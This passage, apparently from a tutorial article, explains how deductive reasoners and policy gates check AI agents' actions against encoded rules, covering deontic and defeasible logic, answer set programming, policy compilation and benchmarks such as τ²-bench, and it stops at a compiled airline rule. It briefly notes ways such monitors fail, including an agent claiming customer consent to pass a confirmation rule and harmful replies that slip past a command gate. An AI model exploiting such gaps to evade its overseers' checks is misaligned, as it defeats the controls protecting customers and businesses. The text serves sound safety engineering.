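# Checking AI decisions against rules with deductive reasoners

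## What does it mean to check a decision by deduction?

Deductive checking tests an AI system's answers and actions against stated rules, which can come from a law, a contract or a company manual. A program works out what follows from the rules and the facts of a case, and the result determines whether an answer reaches its reader or an action goes ahead. The method comes from mathematical logic and the expert systems of the 1970s. Companies and researchers have recently applied it to language models, the systems behind chatbots, and to agents, which are language models that act by sending commands to other software.

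Every such system has four parts. The *encoded rules* are the written policy translated into a formal language that a program can reason with. A person or a language model does this translation, which is called formalisation. The *facts* are statements about the case that the program takes as true, such as "the ticket is basic economy". The *reasoner* is the program that derives what follows from the rules and the facts. The *gate* is the point where software holds a proposed action until the reasoner allows or refuses it.

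In practice the parts can be very small. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, put gates around an AI agent that handles airline bookings. Each gate is a short Python function with the reasoner built in. It takes the command's name, its details and the current state of the booking database, and returns either "allow" or "reject". It never calls a language model or changes the database, so the same input always gives the same verdict.

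### A refund, worked by hand

Suppose a shop's manual requires a manager's approval for any refund over $100, and the shop's AI agent proposes to refund a customer $120. Two encoded rules cover the case, with R standing for any refund:

```
needs_approval(R)  if  amount(R) > limit
refuse(R)          if  needs_approval(R) and not approved(R)
```

The shop's records supply three facts about this refund, r1:

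```
amount(r1) = 120
limit = 100
not approved(r1)
```

Since 120 is more than 100, the first rule yields needs_approval(r1). That fact and the missing approval meet both conditions of the second rule, which yields refuse(r1). The gate holds the money back, and the agent can ask a manager.

Suppose the manager approves the refund, and approved(r1) replaces the last fact. The refund still counts as needing approval, but the second rule no longer applies, so the reasoner cannot derive a refusal. A gate that blocks a request only when the reasoner derives a refusal lets the refund through. Neither result depends on how the agent phrased its request or how confident it sounded.

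This derivation used *forward chaining*, applying rules to the facts until it reached a conclusion. *Backward chaining* starts from the question, in this case "refuse r1?". The reasoner finds a rule with that conclusion, turns the rule's conditions into new questions, and repeats this until it reaches facts. Backward chaining gives the same answer here but looks up only the facts that bear on the question, which helps when a person has to supply them.

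### What follows, what conflicts and what stays open

Rules and facts *entail* a statement when the statement must be true whenever they are. They *contradict* a statement when they entail its negation. Often they do neither, and the statement remains open. *Prove What You Can* (2026), a study of logical reasoning by language models, labels these cases "True", "False" and "Uncertain".

A set of statements is *satisfiable* when all of them can be true together. We can test mechanically whether a set of statements entails a conclusion by adding the conclusion's negation and checking whether the result is satisfiable. For example, if we add the claim that the gate should not refuse r1 to the two refund rules and the three original facts, no situation makes all six statements true, so the rules and facts entail the refusal. An SMT solver is a program that runs this kind of test on logical formulas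 with numbers and other data types.

*A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (An, Bayless and colleagues) describes an Amazon service that checks chatbot answers with such a solver. Its verdicts include "Valid", "Invalid" and "Satisfiable", which match the three cases above, and "Impossible", for a case whose premises already conflict with the rules. Contradictory premises entail every statement, so without the "Impossible" verdict, a muddled description of a case could make any answer look proven.

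After the manager's approval, the two refund rules no longer entail a refusal, but strictly they do not entail that there is no refusal either, since the shop might have other grounds for refusing. Many reasoners settle such open statements with the *closed-world assumption*, which counts whatever they cannot derive as false. The assumption also deals sensibly with a database that has no entry for an approval, because the reasoner then concludes that no approval was given and the refund is refused.

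Missing data can also let an action through when it should be blocked. If a rule refuses refunds to accounts with a fraud warning and the fraud database is down, the reasoner finds no warning and allows the refund. The agent checker in *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) guards against this by treating missing or malformed data as an error, distinct from "false", and denying the action if any relevant rule produces an error. The checker is written in Lean, a language for programs and machine-checked proofs about them. Reddy and colleagues made the opposite choice for failures of the gate itself. If a gate crashes, the command goes through, because they did not want faulty gates to block legitimate work.

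A designer can instead *deny by default*, refusing every action unless some rule permits it. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder advised designers to "base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion" and credited the principle to a suggestion from 1965. The refund example then needs a third rule that permits approved refunds. If the author forgets to write it, the result is a *false refusal*, which stops something the written policy allows. In a system that permits by default, a forgotten prohibition produces a *false approval*, which lets through something the policy forbids. Customers complain about false refusals, but false approvals can go unnoticed for a long time.

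A reasoner is *sound* if everything it derives follows from the rules and facts, and *complete* if it can derive everything that follows from them. A sound but incomplete reasoner will sometimes miss a refusal or a permission. Which of these omissions causes harm depends on whether the system allows or refuses actions by default.

An and colleagues use "soundness" in another sense, to mean one minus the share of all decisions in which the system wrongly declares an answer valid. They aim for at least 99%. A reader who knows the logical term could easily overestimate this guarantee, since a system that approved nothing would score 100%.

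### Trained classifiers and LLM judges

The more familiar way to screen an AI system's output is to train a classifier. Developers collect examples, label each as acceptable or not, and adjust a model until its scores match the labels. The classifier can pick up patterns that nobody has put into words, such as the tone of a scam, but the $100 limit isn't written anywhere in it. If the shop raises the limit to $150, the developers need new examples, whereas whoever wrote the encoded rules changes one number.

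An *LLM judge* is a language model that reads the written policy and an output and judges whether the output complies, without a formal derivation. It can work from the policy without formalising it, and it can handle words like "reasonable". Reddy and colleagues object that a judge adds another model call whose result is partly random. *Tether* (2026), which describes a rule checker for coding agents, objects that such monitors offer no provable guarantee.

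Sankar and colleagues ran both kinds of check on the same agents in τ²-bench, a test in which an AI agent serves simulated customers under a written company policy. Replaying an episode's log shows exactly whether a command broke the encoded rules, and with LEANGUARD in place, no command that broke these rules ran. The LLM judge still flagged 88 of the episodes with LEANGUARD. Some of these flags were mistakes, including 18 cases in which the judge objected to switching on roaming although trusted records showed that the customer's phone was abroad. Others concerned requirements in the written policy that nobody had encoded. The judge was less reliable than the reasoner on the encoded rules, but only the judge could check the requirements that had not been encoded.

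Amazon's figures show a different trade-off. On a test set of 1,689 statements, An and colleagues report 10 false approvals for their service at its strictest setting and 30 for a panel of three LLM judges at the equivalent setting. But the service accepted only 169 of the 1,131 valid statements, while the judges accepted 366. A business that has to answer its customers may find the additional false refusals hard to accept.

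The two methods can also be combined. *ToolGuardian* (2026), a study of security rules for agents' tools, reports encouraging results from a language model that was given prepared facts, explicit policy guidance and a fixed answer format. This task is much narrower than judging raw code directly.

### A guarantee with four conditions

Deduction is attractive because it can guarantee that no forbidden action occurs, provided that the encoded rules express the policy's intended meaning, the facts are true, the reasoner is correct, and every action passes through the gate. Each of these four conditions can fail separately. Sankar and colleagues prove a version of this guarantee for LEANGUARD and list their assumptions.

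Errors in the rules are the hardest to notice. *ToolGuardian* points out that a deterministic reasoner can give the same wrong verdict every time because of a bad rule or a missing exception. *Sequent-Prover* (2026), a paper on training language models to write input for SMT solvers, describes the same risk in translation. If the model drops a premise or reverses an implication, the solver returns a correct result about the wrong problem. Reddy and colleagues audited each of their airline gates and found that the gate for cancellations was right in all 161 of its refusals, while another, equally deterministic gate was right in only 5% of its refusals.

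A deductive check can also fail when its facts are wrong, a risk that is greatest when they come from the agent being checked. LEANGUARD takes its facts from the company's own records and ignores claims in the conversation, so an agent cannot get past the confirmation rule by saying that the customer has agreed. In the experiments, however, a second language model stood in for the screen on which customers confirm a change, and it sometimes generated confirmations incorrectly, so the reasoner applied a good rule to a false fact.

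The best-supported condition is that the reasoner is correct. Sankar and colleagues defined their rule language mathematically, independently of the reasoner, and proved that the reasoner's decisions match this definition for every possible history of events. No comparable proof exists for the translation of an English manual into rules, because the manual has no mathematical definition to compare the rules with.

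The requirement that every action pass through the gate goes back to *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force. The report describes a "reference monitor" that checks every attempt by a program to use data, devices or other programs. The monitor had to be tamper-proof, run every time, and be small enough to analyse and test completely. Anderson's panel applied these requirements to a Honeywell operating system and found that most of it ran with the memory checks switched off. The system and its supporting software came to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse. By comparison, LEANGUARD's rules for three τ²-bench businesses take up 583 lines.

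A small gate can still be incomplete. LEANGUARD checks commands but not the text of replies. In a separate test with deliberate attacks, those that did harm through the reply succeeded in 30.2% of customer-service and travel episodes with the guard and 41.0% without it.

### From expert systems to AI guardrails

Expert systems of the 1970s paired a store of if-then rules with a general program for applying them. Law was an early subject, and TAXMAN, for instance, dealt with American corporate tax. Their builders usually had to get the rules from a human specialist, which was slow. Sergot, Sadri and colleagues (1986) observed in *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* that legislation avoids most of this work because its rules are already written down. In the summer of 1983 Sadri, then a student, translated about 50 of the 73 pages of the British Nationality Act 1981 into Prolog,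 a programming language built on logic, without expert legal help. By December a part with about 150 rules ran on a microcomputer with 128 kilobytes of memory. Sergot and colleagues estimated that the complete act would take about 500 rules.

The program worked by backward chaining. To determine whether a man named Peter was a British citizen on 16 January 1984, it prompted the user for Peter's date and place of birth and details of his father. The user could type "why" to learn the purpose of a question, or "how" to see the rules behind the answer. Where the act used a vague phrase, the program gave a qualified answer, such as that Peter is a citizen if he is of good character.

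Sergot and colleagues also ran into the limits of their tools. Prolog is incomplete because it sometimes loops for ever instead of proving things that follow from the rules. The closed-world assumption caused a subtler problem. Under the act, a newborn found abandoned in the United Kingdom counts as the child of a qualifying parent "unless the contrary is shown". For a child of unknown parents, the program could not derive that a parent qualified. A plain closed-world encoding would have taken that failure as showing the contrary and denied citizenship, the opposite of the act's intended result. The researchers got round this by having the program ask the user for the negative information directly.

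Business rules engines brought the same separation of rules from program code to finance and insurance from the early 1990s, so a company could change a discount or a lending criterion without rewriting its software. Access control developed alongside them from the work of Anderson and of Saltzer and Schroeder. Later standards gave it a dedicated rule engine that returns "permit" or "deny" for requests such as Alice's request to view a document. Both kinds of system mostly handled structured records and requests, which did not require interpreting free text.

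Language models brought new things to check, first chatbot answers and then the actions of agents. Amazon made its service for checking chatbot answers generally available on 6 August 2025 (AWS, *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, 2025). An and colleagues call it the first such product from a major cloud provider. For agents, *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) blocks an action whenever its rules derive Deny for it, much as the refund example derives refuse(r1). *Tether* goes beyond the commands an agent issues and checks their observed effects, since a harmless-looking script can open a network connection once it runs. Sergot and colleagues suggested in 1986 that an airline might use logic to apply its rules on refunds and changed reservations. Forty years later, Reddy and colleagues tested gates that do nearly that, except that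 an AI agent now asks to cancel the booking.

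## Which logics can express duties, exceptions and priorities?

Ordinary if-then logic was enough for the shop's $100 refund limit. Most written policies are harder to encode because they also contain exceptions, conflicting rules, and duties that apply only after someone breaks another duty.

Suppose the manual also forbids refunds on sale items but promises refunds on faulty goods, and a customer returns a faulty sale item. If both rules are encoded as plain implications, they yield both "refund" and "do not refund", and any verdict follows from that contradiction. Learning that the item is faulty cannot cancel the ban, because in ordinary logic a new fact can add conclusions but never withdraw one. The author can rewrite the ban to cover only sale items that are not faulty, but then each new exception requires editing every rule it affects, and the encoded rules match the manual's wording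 less and less.

Violations cause a different problem. If an encoded rule states that every refund over $100 has a manager's approval, and the agent has paid out $120 without one, the facts contradict the rules. A person would say that the rule still holds and that the agent broke it. The manual may also prescribe what to do next, such as reporting the payment to the manager the same day. Philosophers call a duty that arises because someone has violated another duty a *contrary-to-duty obligation*.

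### Standard deontic logic and the gentle murderer

*Deontic logic* studies what follows from statements about obligation, permission and prohibition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) also counts notions such as blame and "the least one can do" among its subjects, but the best-known system, *standard deontic logic*, keeps to three operators. O(A) means that A is obligatory, and permission and prohibition are shorthand for statements about obligation:

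```
P(A)  =  not O(not A)      A is permitted
F(A)  =  O(not A)          A is forbidden
Axiom D:  O(A) implies not O(not A)
```

Axiom D rules out conflicting duties. In the usual interpretation, O(A) is true if A is true in every ideal world, meaning every world in which everyone does what they ought to do. Axiom D then requires that at least one ideal world exists. If A entails B, then O(A) entails O(B), because B is true in every ideal world where A is true. This principle is often called *inheritance*.

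In 1984 the philosopher James Forrester published a case that breaks this system. One ought not to kill, but if one does kill, one ought to do it gently. With k for "Smith kills Jones" and g for "Smith kills Jones gently", the derivation runs as follows:

```
1.  O(not k)          premise
2.  k implies O(g)    premise
3.  g entails k       killing gently is killing
4.  k                 fact
5.  O(g)              from 2 and 4
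6.  O(k)              from 3 and 5, by inheritance
7.  not O(not k)      from 6, by axiom D
```

Line 7 contradicts line 1, although the two norms seem compatible. *Session 2*, a set of course notes on the case from Ruhr University Bochum, attributes the problem to inheritance. A logic that tolerates contradictions would not solve it, because line 6 would still imply that Smith is obliged to kill.

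Another repair is to write the second norm as O(k implies g), with the whole conditional inside the operator. This blocks line 5, but the norm then adds nothing to line 1, because "not k" entails "k implies g". For the same reason, line 1 also entails a duty to kill brutally if one kills at all.

Company policies often include rules for what an agent must do when it breaks another rule. For example, an agent must not email customer data outside the firm, but if it does, it must send the data encrypted. Sending encrypted data is still sending data, so once the agent breaks the first rule, standard deontic logic derives a duty to send the data, which contradicts that rule. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* describes similar inconsistencies in many related systems.

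*Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter, 2023) sorts a dozen deontic paradoxes by the principle that causes them. Under inheritance, which extends a duty to whatever it entails, a duty to mail a letter implies a duty to mail it or burn it. Axiom D, which rules out conflicting duties, fails when someone has promised to meet a friend for dinner but a child needs to go to hospital. The logic then makes everything obligatory, whereas by common sense the child comes first.

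Three rules about a cottage show how an exception differs from a rule that applies after a violation. There must be no fence; if there is a fence, it must be white; and if the cottage is by the sea, there may be a fence. The seaside rule is an exception, which cancels the ban. The colour rule applies when someone has broken the ban, and a white fence is still undesirable. Many reasoners settle conflicts by letting the more specific rule win, and both of these rules are more specific than the ban. *An Update Semantics for Defeasible Obligations* (2013) warns that this method can interfere with the possibility of violating a norm. A reasoner that treated the colour rule as an exception would approve any white fence.

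### Rules with priorities

*Defeasible logic* gives up the assumption that a rule always delivers its conclusion when its conditions are true. In the version that Maher, in *Propositional Defeasible Logic has Linear Complexity*, analyses, facts and strict rules work as in ordinary logic, while defeasible rules hold unless something overrides them. "Defeaters" can block a conclusion but never support one. A superiority relation records which rule beats which. Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues (2012), in *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic*, add duties and permissions. In their notation, slightly simplified, the shop's rule and its exception become:

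```
r1:  sale_item            =>O  not refund
r2:  sale_item, faulty    =>P  refund
r2 > r1
```

A rule with the arrow =>O concludes an obligation, and one with =>P concludes a permission. To reach a defeasible conclusion, the reasoner needs a rule that supports it and whose conditions hold. For every rule with the opposite conclusion, the reasoner must either show that the rule's conditions fail or find a stronger applicable rule supporting the original conclusion. It must also check that facts and strict rules alone do not prove the opposite. For a sale item with no recorded fault, the conditions of r2 fail and the ban stands. For a faulty one, r2 applies and outranks r1, so the reasoner withdraws the ban and derives a permission without any change to the wording of r1.

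Without the ranking, the two rules would block each other and the reasoner would reach neither conclusion. Governatori and colleagues give the example of a park that vehicles must not enter but emergency vehicles must. If the two rules are unranked, the reasoner derives no duty either way for an emergency vehicle, so entering is *weakly permitted*, meaning only that the reasoner cannot derive a ban. A *strong permission* needs a rule that grants it. A gate that denies by default should require a strong permission, while one that allows by default will act on a weak one, even if it results from an unresolved conflict between rules.

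The gentle murderer no longer causes a contradiction. Here are the two norms, with an exception for self-defence:

```
m1:                 =>O  not kill
m2:  kill           =>O  gentle
m3:  self_defence   =>P  kill
m3 > m1
```

If Smith kills Jones and is not acting in self-defence, m1 yields a duty not to kill and m2 a duty to be gentle. The first duty is consistent with the fact of the killing because in this logic an unfulfilled duty is a violation, not a contradiction. Only rules whose conclusion is a duty can produce one, so the fact that gentle killing is killing never produces a duty to kill. If Smith acted in self-defence, m3 overrides m1 and there is no violation.

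Governatori and colleagues also have an operator for compensation, written ⊗. The rule "=>O a ⊗ b" makes a obligatory and, if a goes unfulfilled, makes b obligatory in its place. They use it for a contract in which a customer must pay an invoice within seven days, or else pay 5% interest, or else pay 10%:

```
invoice  =>O  pay_in_7_days ⊗ pay_5%_interest ⊗ pay_10%_interest
```

A customer who pays late with 10% interest has complied with this rule, though less well than one who paid on time. Under three separate rules, the same customer would have broken two and been judged non-compliant overall. The chain makes more sense for a contract that sets a charge for late payment.

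A ⊗ chain suits murder less well. The chain "=>O not kill ⊗ gentle" yields the same two duties, but a gentle killer then counts as compliant to a lesser degree. Governatori and colleagues encode an Australian ban on unlicensed lending this way, with a civil penalty of 2,000 units as the second link, so an unlicensed lender that pays the penalty also counts as compliant to a lesser degree. Whoever encodes the rules has to decide from the written policy whether a penalty is a fee for a permitted option or a punishment for a wrong.

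### Penalties for violated norms

*Answer set programming* treats encoded rules as a search problem. A solver looks for *answer sets*, which are collections of statements that satisfy all the rules and contain nothing that the rules do not support. The standard language has no ranking of rules, so authors usually write exceptions with "not", meaning "cannot be derived":

```
forbidden(refund) :- sale_item, not faulty.
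```

Calegari et al., in *Defeasible Systems in Legal Reasoning*, encoded a rule that makes doctors liable for harm and an exception for doctors who used their knowledge correctly. When they left the two as conflicting rules, the solver returned no result. It found an answer once they wrote the exception into the liability rule with "not".

Hatschka and colleagues use *weak constraints* instead, which attach a penalty to an unwanted answer. The sale-item rule with its exception takes one line in their notation:

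```
:~ -F(refund), sale_item, not faulty.   [1:2]
```

This charges 1 point at level 2 to any answer in which a refund is not forbidden although the item is on sale and has no recorded fault. A shared core of rules states that nothing is both obligatory and forbidden, that the agent does what is obligatory, and that it does nothing forbidden. The core also charges 1 point at level 1 for every duty or ban, so that the solver does not invent needless ones. Any saving at a higher level outweighs all costs at lower levels. Four candidate answers remain:

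| Candidate answer | Cost with no recorded fault | Cost if the item is faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Refund forbidden, agent does not refund | 1 at level 1 | 1 at level 1 |
| Refund obligatory, agent refunds | 1 at level 2 and 1 at level 1 | 1 at level 1 |
| Neither, agent refunds | 1 at level 2 | 0 |
| Neither, agent does not refund | 1 at level 2 | 0 |

If no fault is recorded, the lowest-penalty answer keeps the ban on refunds. If the item is faulty, the solver drops the ban, and the agent may choose whether to give a refund.

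The gentle murderer needs two penalties, one for each norm:

```
:~ -F(kill).                 [1:3]
:~ Do(kill), -O(gentle).     [1:2]
Do(kill) :- Do(gentle).
Do(kill).
```

The killing is a fact, and the core excludes answers in which a forbidden act happens, so every answer incurs the penalty point at level 3. The answer with the lowest total penalty makes gentleness obligatory and has Smith kill gently. It contains no duty to kill, because that would add another point. But it also omits the ban on killing, which appears only as a penalty. This is enough for choosing the least bad action, but someone who wants a list of broken rules has to infer it from the penalties. Defeasible deontic logic, by contrast, keeps the broken duty among its conclusions.

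Penalties can also express trade-offs that a simple ranking cannot. If three minor duties together matter as much as one major duty, the rule writer can give each minor duty a weight of 1 and the major one a weight of 3. The drawbacks are that somebody has to choose the weights and that every duty becomes comparable with every other. Hatschka and colleagues tried their method on a Pac-Man player with ethical rules and found that even simple norms can need many constraints. Duties to maintain a condition are even harder to express. For example, "See to it that the child stays dry" may require keeping the child indoors when rain is coming, which no ban on a single action captures.

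Other researchers have expressed duties in answer set programming without using weights. *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (2025) represents obligations as constraints that stop applying when other rules prove the contrary. Cabalar and Moar built deolingo, an extension that distinguishes a dilemma, in which every option breaks some norm, from a contrary-to-duty case. Governatori (2024), in *An ASP Implementation of Defeasible Deontic Logic*, runs the logic of priorities on an answer set solver, so a designer can write rules in that logic and use the solver to compute what follows from them.

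Evidence can also conflict. *A Four-Valued Normative Intermediate Representation for ASP-Oriented Compliance Reasoning* (2026) covers how engineers check products against a technical standard before certification, when documents and simulations may disagree. The checker distinguishes four cases for each fact: support for it, support against it, both, or neither. Writing only "not faulty" combines two of these cases, an item that passed inspection and an item that nobody inspected.

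### What each formalism can express, and at what cost

*Datalog* is a language of if-then rules over a finite set of facts. Its rules can refer to themselves, so a few lines can define everyone above an employee in the management chain. SMT solvers suit rules about amounts and dates. *Description logics* describe classes and the relations between them, and are the basis of OWL, the web's standard language for such descriptions. If a hospital declares that cancer records are health records and that health records are protected information, one ban on reading protected information covers both.

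Computer scientists measure a problem's difficulty by how running time grows with the size of the input. In *linear* time, doubling the input roughly doubles the running time. *Polynomial* time grows like a fixed power of the input's size and is usually manageable. No known method for NP-complete or coNP-complete problems is fast on every input, although solvers often do well in practice.

| Formalism | What it expresses well | Does it always finish? | Cost |
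|---|---|---|---|
| Datalog | Recursive if-then rules over stored records | Yes | Polynomial in the number of facts when the rules are fixed |
| Propositional defeasible logic | Exceptions and priorities | Yes | Linear |
| Answer set programming | Exceptions, choices between options, penalties | Yes, if the set of objects is finite | coNP-hard even without variables |
| SMT | Numbers, dates and combinations of conditions | Yes for linear arithmetic without "for all"; otherwise it may give up or run on | NP-complete for linear arithmetic, higher for richer theories |
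| Description logic (OWL 2) | Hierarchies of classes and relations | Yes | Polynomial in restricted versions, doubly exponential for the full language |

The polynomial bound for Datalog is its *data complexity*, which is measured with the rules fixed and only the facts growing. This suits a company with a few hundred rules and millions of records. If the rules can grow too, the worst case is exponential.

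The linear result comes from Maher, who contrasts it with answer set programming, where deciding whether a statement belongs to every answer set is coNP-hard. Governatori and colleagues report that their version with duties and permissions is also linear. Both results concern *propositional* rules, which contain no variables. A rule about "any customer, any order and any item" must first be copied for every combination of the three, so 1,000 of each would produce a billion copies. For a related logic designed to handle large rule sets, *Rethinking Defeasible Reasoning* (2020) gives linear complexity without variables and exponential complexity for arbitrary theories.

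SMT solvers and description logics have no built-in way for one rule to override another. *Handling irresolvable conflicts in the Semantic Web* (2024) describes a compliance checker whose designers chose OWL 2 to keep computation manageable and acknowledged that it could not represent overridden norms. One workaround puts cases that meet an exception into a special subclass, but the rule author must then write the exceptions out by hand. This is a small nuisance for a policy with a few numeric limits, where SMT may still be the best choice, but a statute full of "notwithstanding" clauses needs explicit priorities.

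### Checking a whole process in advance

A company may also want to know, before anyone follows a procedure, whether any path through it could break the rules. *Proving Regulatory Compliance* (Colombo Tosatto, Governatori and van Beest, 2021) studies this problem for procedures without loops, in which each task runs at most once. A procedure is *fully compliant* if every possible run satisfies the obligations and *partially compliant* if at least one run does. The paper compares eight versions of the problem, which differ in whether there is one obligation or several, whether obligations apply throughout or only under certain conditions, and whether they mention only simple statements such as "approved" or can use formulas such as "approved, or under the limit and not on sale".

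*Business Process Full Compliance with Respect to a Set of Conditional Obligation* (2020) showed that checking full compliance takes polynomial time when the obligations use simple statements, even if there are many conditional obligations. When obligations use formulas, the problem is coNP-complete, even with a single obligation that always applies.

Colombo Tosatto and colleagues prove this using a standard coNP-complete problem, testing whether a logical formula is true for every combination of its variables' values. They turn the formula into a procedure with one fork per variable, where one branch makes the variable true and the other makes it false. The runs then cover every combination, and twenty forks give 1,048,576 of them. If the only obligation is that the formula must hold throughout, the procedure is fully compliant exactly when the formula is true for every combination.

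Partial compliance is harder to check than full compliance because a checker can test full compliance one obligation at a time, but for partial compliance it must find a single run that satisfies every obligation. Checking partial compliance is NP-complete in six of the eight versions, including one with several simple obligations that always apply. Only the version with one simple obligation that always applies has a known polynomial-time method, and the complexity with one simple conditional obligation is still open.

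A gate avoids this extra work because it checks one proposed action in one known state. But a gate that looks no further ahead can approve an action after which every way of finishing the job breaks some rule.

### Duties attached to a verdict

Most gates return "allow" or "deny", but many policies allow an action on condition that a duty is carried out afterwards. Joshi, Finin and colleagues (2026) built AgenticRei, a prototype that returns these duties with its verdict. In *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems*, they argue that Rego and Cedar, two policy languages widely used in industry, have no construct for such duties.

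AgenticRei intercepts each command or message from an agent and reduces it to a subject, an action and a resource. A reasoner outside the language model checks these against rules written in OWL and returns "permit", "prohibit" or "default-deny". A permission can carry an obligation. In one example, an agent may install software on a company machine but must then notify the chief information security officer. The system registers the obligation with a deadline before the agent sees the result, and raises an alarm if the deadline passes. If any internal failure occurs, the system denies the request.

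A banking example combines duties, exceptions and priorities. The policy forbids a payments agent to make high-value payments by itself. A higher-priority permission overrides this ban if the agent presents an approval from the treasury, but it also creates a duty to file a report with the US financial-crime authority within 15 days. A *dispensation*, a rule that waives a duty, removes the reporting duty for customers whom the law exempts. Raising the threshold for high-value payments requires changing a recorded rule, so nobody can do it unnoticed in a settings file.

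The same example shows how easily an author can leave something out. The printed policy denies by default, and its only permission to make payments requires treasury approval. On its own, it would therefore refuse even a small routine payment that lacked that approval.

In preliminary timings on a single machine, Joshi and colleagues found that a decision took under 10 milliseconds from end to end, including any lookup of obligations. The reasoner's own query took less than 1 millisecond, and most of the remaining time went to communication between programs. The reasoner is fast because it works out the consequences of the stable rules when it loads them, so each decision needs little more than a lookup. These figures suggest that attached duties need not slow an agent down, but Joshi and colleagues report no test on a large rule set or comparison with another engine.

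Parts of AgenticRei are still simulated or unfinished. The prototype checks an approval by comparing the issuer's name with a trusted list, without verifying a cryptographic signature, so there is no evidence yet that it can detect a forged approval. Joshi and colleagues are still connecting it to the software that runs agents in production. Once AgenticRei permits an action, it cannot force the agent to carry out any duty attached to that action. It tracks the deadline and leaves compliance checks to a later audit. Joshi and colleagues plan to accept digitally signed receipts as proof that, for instance, the authority received the report.

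## How is a written policy turned into encoded rules?

The shop's refund policy took two lines of logic, but a company manual can run to dozens of pages. Whoever encodes it must decide which sentences are rules, which actions each rule governs, and how the rules combine.

People and machines can divide this work in three ways. In hand encoding, a person reads the policy and writes the rules, as Sadri did with the British Nationality Act and Reddy and colleagues did for their airline gates. In model-assisted encoding, a language model drafts the rules and a person reviews them, as Amazon's customers do when preparing policies for its chatbot checker. In automatic compilation, a language model drafts the rules and a program filters them, and nobody reads each rule before it takes effect.

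Encoding a policy by hand takes time and skill, and the encoded rules may not cover the whole policy. Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, cite a team that prepared a safety policy of 88 rules for an agent working with medical records and then hand-coded only 23. People can also misread a policy, and two people may encode the same sentence differently.

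### Drafting with a model and a reviewer

*AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) splits the work into pieces small enough to review one at a time. It produces rules in the access-control language Cedar, which permits a request when at least one "permit" rule matches it and no "forbid" rule does. Cedar's tools can also translate two policies into formulas, which an SMT solver compares over every possible request.

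Their running example is a musician who shares an album through a web app. Band members and the producer may download tracks, nobody may download a track under embargo, fans may stream released tracks, and the app denies everything else. A language model first proposes a vocabulary for these rules, and the choice of vocabulary already settles part of their meaning. Here are two ways to express "band member", where "principal" is the person making the request and "resource" is the track:

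```
principal.role == "band member"
resource.album.band.members.contains(principal)
```

Under the first version, a member of any band may download the album, while under the second, only members of the band that made it may do so. Every later check uses the approved vocabulary, so none can reveal the mistake if the reviewer accepts the first version.

The model then maps which sentences govern which requests. The system asks the reviewer to settle ambiguous sentences. For example, "The producer may also download any track" could give the producer a separate right to download, or it could mean that only a band member who is also the producer may do so. The system also asks whether a list of permitted cases is complete when the document doesn't say. Finally, the model writes one short condition per sentence, and the reviewer sees it in plain English next to the source sentence.

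A program uses the approved pieces to calculate two bounds, the requests that the policy must allow and the most that it may allow. The model then writes the policy. The solver checks it against both bounds and, if it fails, returns a specific request as a counterexample. When Vatsa and colleagues deliberately deleted the embargo rule, the solver returned a case in which the producer downloads an embargoed track.

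AutoCedar's policies permitted exactly the right requests for 178 of 200 written requirements, judged against separately prepared reference policies. When the same model wrote Cedar directly, it got 132 right. AutoCedar finished 197 cases, and all 197 policies passed their solver checks, but 19 differed from the reference. All 19 differences came from errors in the approved bounds, most often a lower bound that required access the reference denies.

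Vatsa and colleagues have not yet tested the system with human reviewers approving the pieces, so it is unknown how many of these faults a person would catch. The requirements were also more explicit than those in real manuals, because a language model had written them from structured specifications.

Mondl and colleagues compile Cedar rules without a human reviewer. A language model drafts the rules from the agent's instructions, its tool descriptions and the policy documents. Cedar's own tools reject drafts with syntax errors, unknown names, contradictions or rules that can never apply, and an LLM judge compares the remaining drafts with the original text.

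Mondl and colleagues applied this to the 88-rule medical policy, added some technical rules from the earlier team's software, and replayed recordings of an agent at work. Even in runs where the 23 hand-coded rules had found nothing wrong, the Cedar rules would have blocked 167 of 300 ordinary tasks. They read this as evidence of broader coverage. However, the agent tried to change a record in only 86 of those runs, and the rules blocked 85 of them. A gate that refused every change would have blocked all 86. They did not measure how many refusals were correct, although they warn that overly strict rules lead developers to switch the protection off.

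### A test with a right answer

Telling useful refusals from false ones requires tasks with a known correct outcome. τ²-bench, the customer-service test used in the LEANGUARD experiments, has 50 such tasks for an airline, 115 for a retailer and 114 for a telecom company. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced the original airline and retail tasks, and *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added the telecom tasks.

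The agent has tools for reading and changing the company's database, and a second language model plays the customer, following instructions the agent cannot see. In one airline task, the customer wants to fly to San Francisco instead of Los Angeles but has a basic economy ticket. The policy forbids the change but allows cancellation within 24 hours of booking, so the agent should refuse the change and offer to cancel and rebook. In the telecom tasks, the customer also has tools, such as a switch for airplane mode, and the agent has to talk the customer through using them.

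For airline and retail tasks, a program compares the final database with the only correct one and checks that the agent's replies contained any required information. Telecom tasks test the final state directly, for example by checking whether the phone has service.

Customer service needs consistency, so Yao and colleagues also introduced a measure called pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at the same task. If it succeeds in c of n attempts, the estimate for that task is

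```
pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)
```

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. An agent that succeeds in four of five attempts has a pass^1 of 80% but a pass^2 of 6/10, or 60%.

A passing score does not prove compliance. Yao and colleagues point out that an agent can return a customer's goods without the required confirmation and still leave the database in the correct state. Barres and colleagues also found that the simulated customers made errors in 47% of the airline conversations they reviewed, and in 13% the errors made the task impossible to complete.

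### From a sentence to an enforced rule

Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, describe a compiler that turned the airline and retail policies into gates for the agent. One airline rule comes from the sentence "Basic economy flights cannot be modified." In its final form, slightly relabelled, it looks like this:

```
id:         AIR-AUTO-FBD-03
type:       forbidden
condition:  cabin_is_basic_economy
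tools:      update_reservation_flights
clause:     "Basic economy flights cannot be modified."
```

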